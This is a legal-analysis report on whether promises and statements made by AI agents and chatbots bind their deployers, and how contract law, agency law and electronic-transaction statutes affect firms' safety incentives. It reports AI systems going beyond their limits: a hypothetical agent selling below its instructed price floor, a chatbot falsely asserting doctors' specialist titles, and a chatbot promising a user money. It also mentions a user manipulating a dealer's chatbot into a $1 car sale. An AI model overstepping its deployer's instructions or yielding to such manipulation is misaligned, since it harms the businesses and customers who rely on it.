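# When an AI agent's promises bind its deployer, and what that does to safety incentives

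## What it means for a firm to be bound by software

A promise binds a firm when a court will make the firm keep it or pay for breaking it. Until recently, a person, such as a clerk or sales manager, nearly always made the promise. Firms now also use AI agents, which are programs that answer customers, quote prices and close sales while nobody at the firm monitors the conversation. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes earlier language models, which produce text on request, from agents, which plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement. Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, call agents that can spend money or enter contracts "Transactional Agents".

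AI agents sometimes make promises that the firm using them never approved. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. Whether such statements bind a firm depends mostly on contract law and agency law, which judges developed for dealings between people. In this report, the deployer is the firm that uses an agent in its own dealings, and the developer is the company that builds and supplies the underlying model or agent product. A commitment is a statement by the agent that would oblige the deployer to do or pay something if it counts as the deployer's statement.

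### The laptop sale

Suppose an online shop runs a chat agent on its website and has instructed it, in text that customers cannot see, to give no discount above 10%. One laptop has a list price of $1,200, so the lowest price the shop has allowed is $1,080. A customer asks whether the price is negotiable, and the agent offers the laptop for $840. The customer accepts, and the website takes the payment automatically.

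The next morning, a manager notices an order at 30% off and wants to cancel it. The laptop is still in the warehouse. The customer didn't trick the agent or know about the 10% limit, and other shops charge about $1,200 for the same laptop.

### What makes a contract

American lawyers usually start from the Restatements, treatises that set out the general principles of judge-made law. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practitioners, writes them. Courts don't have to follow the Restatements but often cite them as if they were law, as Open Casebook's *Remedies* explains. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) collects the contract rules, under which an ordinary contract needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration.

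An offer is a show of willingness to deal that justifies the listener in thinking a "yes" will close the bargain. There is no offer yet if the listener knows, or has reason to know, that the speaker means to take some further step before committing, so "I could ask the manager about $840" is not an offer. The terms must also be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them and to choose a remedy. "This laptop for $840" is definite enough, but "we'll look after you on price" is not. Acceptance is assent to the terms on offer. A customer who insists on a free case with the $840 laptop has made a counter-offer, which the agent (or the shop) would have to accept before there was a contract.

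Consideration is what each side gives to get the other side's promise. Verkerke's *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts* reproduces the Restatement's test, under which the promisor must seek something in exchange for the promise and the other party must give it in exchange for that promise. Open Casebook's *Enforceability* gives a plainer version, in which offering someone a car is a gift but offering it for $10,000 is a bargain. The laptop customer's $840 is consideration. The requirement matters more when the agent makes casual promises. If it tells someone who bought a laptop last month that the shop will send a free bag, that is a gift promise and ordinarily doesn't create a contract.

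CALI's *Contract Formation* recounts that courts once spoke of a "meeting of the minds" but now judge agreement by what people say and do, whatever they privately mean. Lawyers call this the objective test. The standard American illustration is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), decided by the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia. In December 1952 a restaurant owner named Zehmer, who had been drinking, wrote on the back of a restaurant check that he and his wife would sell their farm to Lucy for $50,000, and the couple signed it. Zehmer later maintained that it was a joke and that he had whispered as much to his wife. The court ordered the sale because the two men had discussed the deal for about forty minutes and redrafted the note, which gave Lucy good reason to take it seriously. A speaker's hidden intention counts only when the listener knows that the speaker attaches some unreasonable meaning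 to the words.

English judges apply the same test. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller Gmbh & Company KG* (2010), two companies had a draft agreement for factory production lines that was to have no effect until both signed it. Neither signed, but RTS did much of the work and Müller paid 70% of the agreed £1,682,000. The UK Supreme Court found a contract because the companies' words and conduct showed that they had gone ahead on the agreed terms. The judges noted that when both sides have performed, it is often unrealistic to argue that they didn't mean to make a contract. This argument is weaker for the laptop customer than it was for RTS, because the customer has performed in full but the shop has only taken the money, and did so by machine.

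The objective test makes software easier for contract law to handle, because nobody has to find out what a language model "meant". The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin makes this point about AI agents generally, since courts already judge intention largely from words and acts, and a chat leaves a full record of the words. The shop's hidden 10% limit then looks much like Zehmer's whisper to his wife. But Zehmer wrote the note himself, so the comparison works only if the agent's words count as the shop's, which is a question for agency law.

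### Principal, agent and third party

In law, agency lets one person make deals for another. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), it arises when a principal and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The third party is whoever the agent deals with. In a shop with human staff, the shop is the principal, the sales clerk is the agent and the customer is the third party.

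The clerk can bind the shop in two main ways, and both require a reasonable belief based on what the shop itself said or did. She has actual authority if she reasonably believes that the shop wants her to make the deal, and apparent authority if the customer reasonably believes that she may make it (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). A clerk who was told to give discounts of no more than 10% but sells at 30% off has no actual authority for the sale. She may well have apparent authority, since the shop put her behind the counter. If she does, the shop must honor the sale, and its complaint is against her, because an agent owes the principal a duty to stay within her actual authority.

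When the chat agent takes her place, the shop still resembles a principal and the customer is still the third party, but no one is legally the agent, because software is not a legal person. Stern and Greenwood write that a program can neither enter agreements itself nor bear liability. It cannot consent to act for the shop, it owes the shop no duty, and the shop cannot sue it for the missing $240. "AI agent" is an engineering term and does not imply that the software is an agent in the legal sense.

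The developer is not a party to the laptop sale. It has its own contract with the shop, and any claim the shop has against it depends on that contract and on general liability law. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape how an AI agent behaves, which breaks up the two-party relationship that agency law presupposes. This is true of the laptop sale, where the shop wrote the 10% instruction, the developer trained a model that did not reliably follow it, and the customer typed the question. Stern and Greenwood discuss a company that runs a shopping assistant for consumers. In that case, a court might treat the consumer as the principal and the company as the consumer's legal agent, depending on the terms and on how the consumer set up the assistant. In the laptop sale, the shop runs the agent to sell its own goods, so the shop, as deployer,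 is the natural candidate for principal.

Economists also use the words "principal" and "agent", but Kolt distinguishes their theory, which studies the costs and tradeoffs of delegating work, from agency law, which supplies the legal rules for such relationships. He doubts that the usual economic remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work well on AI agents themselves. If he is right, the law has to put pressure on the people and firms around the software.

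### Promises, statements of fact, and what each is worth

"We will refund you" is a promise, while "Our policy allows refunds" is a statement of fact, which can be false without anyone having promised anything. A customer may hear both as promises, but the legal claims differ. A firm that breaks a contractual promise is generally liable however careful it was. A firm that makes a false statement may be liable for negligent misrepresentation, but only if it failed to take reasonable care and the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Good testing of the agent may therefore help a deployer defend against a misrepresentation claim, but usually not against a claim for breach of contract.

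The damages differ too. Expectation damages put the customer where they would have been if the promise had been performed, while reliance damages put them where they would have been if they had never relied on what they were told. The Restatement commentary in *Remedies* gives the example of a builder who agrees to put up a building for $100,000 and expects to spend $90,000 doing it. If the owner backs out before any work starts, the builder's expectation interest is his $10,000 profit and his reliance interest is zero. If the owner backs out after the builder has spent $60,000, and the builder has been paid nothing and can salvage nothing, his expectation interest is $70,000 (the price less the $30,000 he no longer has to spend) and his reliance interest is $60,000.

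Suppose the shop cancels the laptop order and returns the $840. The customer then buys the same machine elsewhere for $1,200.

| What happened to the customer | Expectation damages | Reliance damages |
|---|---|---|
| Lost nothing but the bargain | $360 | $0 |
| Also passed up a rival's $1,000 offer, since expired | $360 | $200 |

The distinction goes back to Fuller and Perdue's *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages* (1936). They thought the more generous measure needed defending, because to award the value of a promise is to "compensate" someone by giving him something he never had. In their ranking, a plaintiff's claim to a court's help is strongest when the defendant has kept the plaintiff's money, weaker when the plaintiff has only relied on the promise, and weakest when the plaintiff is only disappointed. Their doubt has some force in the laptop case, where the $360 is a windfall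 from a software error, but that is also the sum that would make the shop take the error seriously.

### The questions in order

A court deciding the laptop dispute would work through roughly these questions.

1. Whose statement was it? A program generated the words, and the law has to treat them as the shop's before anything else can follow. Lawyers call this step attribution. Gilbert + Tobin start from the parking machine, where the owner fixed the terms in advance and the machine only passes them on. Nobody at the shop fixed $840.
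2. Was it an offer? The agent named a product and a price and left only the "yes" to the customer, so this one is easy. It would be harder if the reply had read "laptops from around $840".
3. Was there authority? If the court treats the agent like a clerk, the 10% instruction rules out actual authority, and the customer has to point to something the shop did that made the agent look entitled to set the price.
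4. Can mistake undo it? A party that made an error alone, a unilateral mistake, can sometimes escape the contract, usually because the other side knew or should have known. Gilbert + Tobin recount how a user talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into "selling" him a new car for $1. No sensible buyer believes that price. Plenty of sensible buyers would believe 30% off a laptop.
5. Is there liability even without a contract? If the customer loses on any earlier question, a claim over a false statement may remain, and it would normally bring the smaller, reliance-based sum.

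The first and third questions overlap. If the agent is only a tool, like a price tag, its words are the shop's own and authority may never come up, but if it is more like a clerk, authority may decide the case. Much of the legal disagreement about AI agents is about which comparison fits.

### What "safety incentive" means

A safety incentive is the reason a legal rule gives a deployer to take more care that its agent stays within what the deployer allowed it to say and do. That care might be testing before launch, a price check in ordinary code, or an employee who approves unusual discounts. The incentive is as large as the amount the deployer expects to save by taking that care. If the $840 sale binds the shop, each such sale brings in $240 less than the lowest price the shop would accept, so a check that stops ten of them a year saves $2,400. If the shop may cancel the sale and refund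 the customer, the same check saves only a little staff time and avoids annoying some customers.

A deployer can also respond without making the agent more reliable. It can stop the agent from handling prices, which prevents the error but makes the agent less useful. Or it can get someone else to pay for the error, which leaves the agent unchanged. The term also covers only unauthorized commitments. Whether this pressure also reduces larger harms from AI agents is a separate question.

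Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a business whose sales software sells a product for half its value, then report a similar real case. A chief executive had used AI tools to build a shopping site and handle customer service. When the software misquoted prices, he honored the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors. A safety incentive should produce this behavior, in which the firm bears the cost of a mistake and works to avoid the next one. But nothing in their account suggests that a court made him honor the quotes. A firm may honor a bad quote anyway to keep its customers, so the effect of a legal rule is only the care it adds beyond what the firm would already take.

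## Whether an AI system's statement counts as the firm's own

In the laptop dispute, a court must first settle attribution, that is, whether the $840 offer was the shop's statement at all. If it wasn't, the customer has no contract to enforce. Attribution alone doesn't make the shop liable, because the shop could still argue that the price was an obvious mistake.

In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit held an insurer to a policy reinstatement issued by its computer. A driver had an accident after his car insurance had lapsed for non-payment. He then paid the premium, and the computer reinstated his policy from a date before the accident. People at State Farm had known about the accident and let the reinstatement through. The company blamed the computer, but the court reasoned that "if the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault,"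 since a computer only follows the information and directions people give it.

The result favors the laptop customer, but the reasoning applies less well to a chat agent. The 1972 computer followed its programmers' directions, so the judges could trace the bad output to a human oversight. The only rule anyone at the shop wrote prohibited the $840 price, so holding the shop to that price requires a better reason than "someone programmed it that way". Legal scholars have proposed treating the system as a tool, as something like a human agent, or as a legal person.

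### Tool, agent or person

The tool theory treats the chat agent like a price tag, whose words are the shop's because the shop set it up to talk to customers. The best argument for this is that a court need not ask what the machine intended, and the loss falls on the party that chose the machine and can switch it off. In *Can Computers Make Contracts?* (1996), an early study of deals that computers conclude without human review, Tom Allen and Robin Widdison noted that once a machine works out terms for itself, it is a fiction to say that it only communicates its owner's intentions. The fiction can also be harsh, since the owner has to answer for messages that nobody expected. They also considered relaxing the requirement of intention so that a general intention to trade through the machine, which the shop certainly had, would be enough.

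The main difficulty with the tool theory is that it sets no limit on which of the agent's statements count as the firm's. Whether the agent sells the laptop for $840 or for $1, or includes the shop's delivery van in the sale, its words are the shop's, and the shop has to rely on some other doctrine, usually mistake, to get out of a bad deal.

Ian Kerr's *Spirits in the Material World* (1999) looks to agency law instead. Kerr would borrow the rules between principal and third party but not those between principal and agent, which software can't satisfy. Samir Chopra and Laurence White developed this approach in their book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). Its main advantage is that authority has limits, so a court can bind the shop only to deals that a customer could reasonably think it had authorized.

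Chopra and White also sort a system's errors by cause, to ask who could have avoided each one at the lowest cost. In a specification error, the system follows the deployer's rules correctly, but the rules permit a deal the deployer wouldn't want. In an induction error, a system with some discretion wrongly infers that its deployer would accept a deal. In a malfunction, a hardware or software fault keeps the deployer's rules from taking effect. These categories are harder to tell apart with language models. The shop's 10% rule was clear and the agent had received it, so the $840 error might be a malfunction or a bad inference about when the rule applied. Neither the shop nor the developer may be able to tell which.

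Agency law also assumes that the intermediary is a person. If a human clerk sells without authority and the shop isn't bound, the customer can ordinarily sue the clerk, because a person who deals on another's behalf implicitly guarantees that she has the authority to do so. The customer can't sue a chat agent, so if she fails to establish that it had authority, she has no contract claim left. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, address the broader worry that software has no mind. They would judge AI systems by objective standards of behavior and hold the people who use them responsible, so that a firm can't reduce its duties by replacing a person with a program. Their approach deals with the lack of intention, but it still leaves the customer with only the firm to sue.

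If the law gave a program legal personality, the program could be an agent in the full sense, with its own funds or insurance. Companies are already legal persons, so a legal person needn't be human. Allen and Widdison took the proposal seriously but asked what exactly the person would be, since hardware and software can be spread over several sites. The question is harder for the shop's agent, which may combine a model that serves thousands of other firms with instructions that the shop rewrites every week. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017), in *Of, for, and by the People*, object that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability. If the shop could leave its obligations with a program that owned $50, it would have almost no reason to check prices. Air Canada tried something similar when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and it lost.

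In some countries, statutes on electronic transactions partly settle whether an AI system's statement counts as the firm's own. Where no such statute applies, judges have to reason from general principles, as courts in China and Germany recently did.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

On June 29, 2025, a man named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college. According to 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in a Chinese legal newspaper, the chatbot gave him false information about one of the college's campuses and stood by it when he objected. It then offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (US$14,000 in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*) if it was wrong. The chatbot admitted the error after Liang showed it the college's admissions information. It had also suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court,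 and he did, for 9,999 yuan. The defendant was both the chatbot's developer and its deployer.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, gives that date and cites a notice from the court, published on December 29, that the judgment had taken effect. Sixth Tone's report from late January also dates the dismissal to December. The law firm Gowling WLG dates the decision to January 2026, which can't be right because the judgment was already in force on December 29.

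Liang needed the promise to be a "declaration of intent", the civil-law term for a statement by which someone means to bring about a legal effect. The court held that the AI could not make one because it is not a legal person. As 浙江法治报 reports, the judges then gave four reasons why the promise wasn't the company's declaration either:

1. Because the AI is not a legal person, it could not serve as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
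2. The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey its own intention.
3. Ordinary social attitudes and trading habits gave Liang no reasonable basis for relying on a randomly generated promise.
4. Nothing showed that the company had ever outwardly agreed to be bound by what the AI generated.

The first reason can't be enough by itself, because a parking machine isn't a legal person either, and nobody thinks the garage can disown the price on its display. The conclusion must therefore rest mainly on the other three, which depend on the facts. The second doesn't reject the tool theory, only its application to this company, which hadn't used its chatbot that way. The third and fourth concern what the company did and how a sensible user would understand it, which is close to what a common-law court asks about apparent authority.

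Gowling WLG concludes generally that AI-generated statements such as compensation promises do not constitute the provider's intent. That conclusion is broader than the court's reasons support. By CTILS's account, the court tied its finding to the specific circumstances of the case, though the full judgment was not public when those lawyers wrote. The laptop shop differs from the Hangzhou company in those circumstances, because it gave its agent a role in setting prices and its website charged the customer the price the agent had quoted. A court that followed the Hangzhou reasoning could well hold the shop to the $840.

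Without a binding promise, Liang had to show that the false information was a tort, meaning a civil wrong that doesn't depend on a contract. The first issue was whether he had to prove fault. Chinese law holds makers of defective products liable without fault, but the court classed the chatbot as a service, for which a claimant must show that the provider was careless. According to 浙江法治报, the judges reasoned that the service has no single specific use for which its quality could be tested, and that its output is not normally dangerous in itself. They also thought that the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate, and that liability without fault might hold back the industry.

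The judges then said that a careful provider must screen strictly for content that the law prohibits, warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong (with a more immediate warning where serious interests are at stake), and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. It need not guarantee that every answer is true, which CTILS attributes to the huge range of questions people ask a general chatbot. The court found no fault in the company, which had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and in the chat interface. The company also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before it answers.

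Liang would have lost even if the company had been careless. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim, but he produced no evidence of either loss. The court also found that the false answer hadn't materially affected his decisions about applying. The judgment is therefore a limited guide to cases where a user does lose money. It does show that under a fault rule, a provider has to warn users and keep up with the industry. A provider that has done both gains little legally from cutting its error rate further.

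### The clinic's specialists

Aesthetify is a German company that sells cosmetic treatments. Its managing directors are doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. On April 3, 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. When asked which specialist title they held, it said "aesthetic medicine", and in a third answer it called them specialists in "aesthetic treatments". Neither man had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist.

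A consumer association sent the company a warning letter a week later. The company switched the chatbot off and had it reworked. The changes included an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter in ordinary code that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. The company admitted the error but wouldn't sign a binding undertaking not to repeat it, so the association sued. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled for the association on every point. It prohibited the company from using the three titles, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and ordered it to pay the €260 cost of the warning letter.

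The company mainly argued that the chatbot's answers were not its own conduct. It said that the chatbot worked autonomously on statistical probabilities, that no human decided on any single answer, and that the outside firm that built it had trained it only on accurate text from the company's website. The judges replied that German unfair-competition law defines a commercial act broadly enough to include conduct through technical means. They relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice decision about software that assembled contracts from a user's answers, with no human involved in producing the individual document. Because the company had decided to run the chatbot and could set limits on what it said, the court considered it a technical means of communication under the company's control, even though nobody could retrace how it arrived at an answer. In *A chatbot gone astray*, the law firm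 HÄRTING summarizes the ruling as treating the answers as the company's own conduct.

This is the tool theory, and the comparison with the contract software is its weakest part. That software assembled blocks of text that people had written, whereas nobody wrote the sentence about Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The judges acknowledged the possible difference but thought it unimportant, because both programs handled each request without human help. Their best support is the evidence of control, which they drew from how easily the company had fixed the problem. A word filter is good evidence that a company can stop an error it already knows about, but weaker evidence that it could have stopped the error beforehand.

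The judges wrote that even if the company were liable only for failing to take precautions, it should have expected users to ask whether a doctor was a specialist. People considering cosmetic surgery want to know this, and the company advertised the specialist titles of other doctors on its staff. It could have installed the same safeguards before launch. The judges left open whether the result would change if a user provoked the false answer with a loaded question, since the questions in this case were neutral.

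The Hamm court gave permission to appeal its judgment to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the case as not final in June 2026. In late November, the German trade article *KI-Chatbots* (2026) still cited the ruling as a warning to insurance brokers. No appeal decision has come to light.

### Whether the two courts disagree

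The two judgments are formally compatible, even though only one court let a company disown its chatbot's words, because the claims were different. Liang wanted money for a broken promise or a careless statement, so he had to show either a declaration of intent or fault and loss. The German association wanted an order to stop misleading advertising, so it had to show a misleading commercial act that could influence consumers, but not that any patient had lost anything. The Hamm court did not have to decide whether the clinic would owe a free treatment that its chatbot had promised.

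The chatbots also served different purposes. Aesthetify put its chatbot on its own website to book appointments and answer questions about the business. The firm knew the true answers and could list the likely questions in an afternoon. The Hangzhou company offered a general chatbot that could be asked about any college in China. A rule that holds a firm responsible for its chatbot's claims about the firm is much easier to obey than one that covers every subject.

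Some disagreement remains after these allowances, most clearly about what users may reasonably believe. The Hangzhou judges thought it unreasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise. Aesthetify similarly argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check their answers. The Hamm court rejected that argument, saying that many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines err less than humans do. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected customers to distrust it. That last point is strong against any deployer that uses a chatbot to sell, but weaker in Liang's case, where the chatbot offered a large sum during an argument about whether it was right.

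The courts also differ on control. The Hangzhou court required proof of fault partly because the provider had limited ability to predict what the model would generate. The Hamm court found that the company's general power to configure the chatbot was enough to hold it responsible, even though it could not predict a given answer. The Hangzhou reasoning also depends heavily on the chatbot's job. If the college's own admissions chatbot had promised Liang a refund of his application fee, the court's second and third reasons would be much harder to apply, because a college uses such a system to convey its terms.

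DLA Piper reads the Hamm ruling and the Air Canada decision together as an early sign that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other text on a firm's website. That seems right for false statements about the firm's own business. It is less certain that judges will treat promises the same way. The laptop sale falls between the cases because the shop's agent had the same kind of job as the clinic's chatbot, but the customer, like Liang, wants a promise enforced.

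### California's bar on the autonomy defense

California has now restricted by statute Aesthetify's argument that its chatbot had acted autonomously. Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, added a section to the state's Civil Code that applies when a plaintiff sues someone who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly caused the plaintiff harm. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, the defendant may not argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still raise any other affirmative defense and present evidence about causation or foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

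The wording of § 1714.46 doesn't exclude contract claims. It refers to "an action" without specifying the kind, and someone who loses a $360 bargain has arguably suffered a harm. Most of the other evidence suggests that the legislature was thinking of torts. Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025) shows the section in the part of the Code on "obligations imposed by law", which is separate from the part on contracts. The Senate analysis in California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) presents the state's general rule on negligence as the background to the bill. In Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author spoke of AI that had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

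Suppose the laptop customer sues in California. If he claims that the agent carelessly gave false information, the shop can't defend itself by saying that the AI acted alone. It can still argue that it took reasonable care, or that nobody could have foreseen the error. If he claims breach of contract, the shop would more likely argue that it never made the offer, or that the agent had no authority to go below $1,080. The customer has to prove that a contract exists, and he still has to do so even though the shop has lost one defense. His best reply would be that "we never made the offer" amounts to saying that the AI acted alone, at least if the shop's only ground is that no human chose the price. A judge might accept that. But the section contains no rule that an AI system's words are its user's words, so the customer would still have to find one elsewhere.

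## What electronic-agent statutes settle and leave open

The laptop customer in California still needs a rule that attributes the agent's words to the shop. The most likely source is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws drafted for American states to adopt. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

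The commissioners wanted to stop courts from rejecting a deal merely because the parties made it electronically. They say in their introduction that UETA is not a general contracting statute. It applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and a customer who negotiates in a chat window and pays online has plainly agreed.

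Two statements in that introduction are hard to reconcile. The customer's lawyer would quote the statement that the actions of machines that people program and use will bind the user, whether or not a human reviewed the deal. The shop's lawyer would quote the statement that law outside UETA decides whether a record counts as a particular person's. The sections themselves favor the customer but don't fully settle the question.

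### Programs that learn

UETA defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. The laptop agent fits this definition because nobody at the shop reviewed the $840 sale before the website took payment.

In the official comment, the commissioners call an electronic agent a tool and reason that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. They assume that such a program can act only within its preset programming. But they cite Allen and Widdison's 1996 article and write that computers might come to learn from experience and change their own instructions, and that courts could then "construe the definition of electronic agent accordingly".

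The meaning of "accordingly" is unclear. The commissioners probably meant that a learning system would still be an electronic agent, since they wanted courts to recognize the new capabilities. A shop could argue that a model that ignores a 10% limit is not an electronic agent because, unlike State Farm's computer in 1972, it isn't following its programming. That argument is weak because the assumption about preset programming appears only in the comment, not in the definition that the states enacted.

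### Whose act, and whose intention

Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". That wording alone is little help with software, but in the comment the commissioners count the acts of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, to keep courts from ascribing a record to a machine instead of to whoever operates or programs it. A court that followed the comment would reject Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. The comment doesn't settle who is responsible when one company operates the machine and another programs it. The laptop shop did both, since it ran the agent and, in the relevant sense, programmed it by writing its instructions.

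The commissioners' examples are less helpful to the customer. One is a computer programmed to reorder stock when inventory figures fall within set parameters. Another is an employee authorized to type the employer's name on a purchase order. Both act within their limits, unlike the laptop agent. Most of the comment is about proving who sent a message when someone alleges forgery or hacking, but nobody disputes that the $840 offer came from the shop's website. A court would probably treat the offer as the shop's act, but under section 9 the effect of that act depends on the circumstances and other law.

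Under Section 14, an electronic agent and an individual may form a contract, including when the individual freely does something, such as clicking "pay", that they have reason to know will make the system complete the deal. Two electronic agents may also form a contract, even if no human knew about it.

The shop therefore can't escape the sale by pointing out that no employee intended it when it happened. In the commissioners' view, the necessary intention comes from the "programing and use of the machine". In the laptop sale, the programming and the use suggest different intentions. The shop programmed a lowest price of $1,080, but it used the agent to negotiate with strangers who couldn't see that limit. The objective test gives more weight to the use, because the customer could observe it. Still, section 14 establishes only that a contract *may* exist, and it leaves the terms to ordinary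 contract law.

### Who may undo an error

Suppose a customer wants one laptop but types "10", and the shop's website immediately charges for ten. Section 10(2) lets an individual undo an error like this if the shop's system gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The customer must tell the shop promptly about the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms and conditions.

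The shop gets no matching right when its own agent makes the error, because section 10(2) covers only errors made by an individual. The commissioners' comment treats a mistake by the electronic agent as a "system error", governed by the general law of mistake unless a narrow rule in section 10(1) applies. The shop can use that rule only if it and the customer had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors, the shop followed it but the customer didn't, and the customer would have caught the error by following it. Companies that trade every week might set up such a procedure, but someone buying a laptop through a chat window won't have agreed to one.

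The law of mistake would still apply even if the shop objected that section 10 concerns errors in transmission and that the agent went wrong before it sent anything. The commissioners refer errors outside transmission to the law of mistake too.

This asymmetry is deliberate. Two people can often correct a mistake before either acts on it, but an automated system may ship the goods first. The commissioners also wrote that the rule gives the firm an incentive to build safeguards, such as a confirmation screen. Once a firm adds one, section 10(2) no longer covers its customers' mistakes.

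But UETA rewards the shop for catching the customer's errors. A screen that reads "1 laptop, $840, confirm?" does nothing about the agent's bad price, and it may hurt the shop because the customer now has the price in writing twice. The screen would help only if ordinary code behind it compared the price with the $1,080 minimum. UETA doesn't reward that check directly, so the shop's reason to install it depends on how much of the loss the shop must bear under the law of mistake.

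### The condition in E-SIGN

Congress passed its own statute, the E-SIGN Act, in June 2000, codified in the U.S. Code chapter *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*. Under § 7001(h), a court may not deny effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

That condition makes the rule much less useful. The laptop customer must first show that the $840 offer was legally the shop's, and the subsection contains no test for deciding that. A customer who has shown it has already won the argument they needed the statute for. The word "solely" limits the rule further, because a shop that objects to the price or to the agent's lack of authority is not objecting only to the use of software.

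Without the condition, someone could argue that a firm must honor orders that a stranger's program placed in the firm's name. Congress avoided that result by leaving attribution to other law, which in 49 states means UETA and the common law behind it. Under § 7002, a state that adopts the uniform text of UETA may also displace E-SIGN's general rules. Subsection (h) therefore probably matters most in New York, where a court has no UETA comment to rely on when deciding whose act the offer was.

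### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for legislators. Unlike UETA, the Model Law was drafted when modern AI already existed. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, whose output in a particular case nobody can predict except within a range of probabilities. The guide avoids calling these systems "autonomous" because the word could suggest that they have a will of their own.

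Article 7 states the rule that section 9 of UETA only comes close to stating. If the parties have agreed on how to attribute a system's actions, that agreement governs. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a court may not decide differently solely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL would identify the user by asking who has the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the laptop sale, all of these factors point to the shop, and it doesn't matter that the shop didn't know about the $840 offer.

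Article 7 doesn't decide whether the shop must pay, because it leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules. One of them may be Article 8, which countries can include or omit. UNCITRAL made it optional out of concern that a special rule might interfere with national contract law that already handles the problem. Article 8 starts from the position that whoever uses an automated system bears the risk of its output. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it then prevents the other party from relying on an action when two conditions are both true:

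1. The user of the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

The shop would struggle to meet the first condition. The test is objective and asks what a deployer in the shop's position could have expected at the time. A shop therefore gains nothing by never testing its agent, which removes one reason not to look for faults. As more people learn that language models sometimes break their instructions, every deployer will find it harder to argue that a broken instruction was unexpected. The guide also records a suggestion that an action is unexpected only if the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms. It is debatable whether $1,080 is fundamentally different from $840.

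The shop fails the second condition anyway, because a 30% discount is believable. If the agent had instead sold the laptop for $1, the customer should certainly have realized that something was wrong. But the shop might then fail the first condition, because the $1 car at the General Motors dealer has made absurd chatbot prices foreseeable. A strict judge could therefore refuse the shop relief even where the case for it is clearest. That seems unlikely, and Article 8 also preserves the ordinary law of mistake, which the shop could use instead. UNCITRAL deliberately left open who has to prove the two conditions. This could decide a close case, because there is often little evidence of what a customer should have suspected.

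| What happened | UETA | Model Law with Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sells the laptop for $840 | Probably the shop's act; any escape depends on the law of mistake | The shop's act; Article 8 doesn't help, because the customer had no reason for suspicion |
| The agent sells the laptop for $1 | The same analysis, but the shop has a much better mistake argument | The shop's act; the customer can't rely on it if the shop could not have expected it |
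| The customer types "10" for "1" and gets no chance to correct it | The customer may undo the order | Outside Article 8; a United Nations convention of 2005 has a rule for such slips |

### Enactment so far

No country appears to have enacted the Model Law yet, though UNCITRAL's (2025) overview of adoptions, dated May 2025, has no column for it and so doesn't show whether any has. Adoption is usually slow. UNCITRAL lists 13 states with legislation based on or influenced by its 2017 model law on electronic versions of transferable documents. It lists over 90 for its model law on electronic commerce, but that one dates from 1996.

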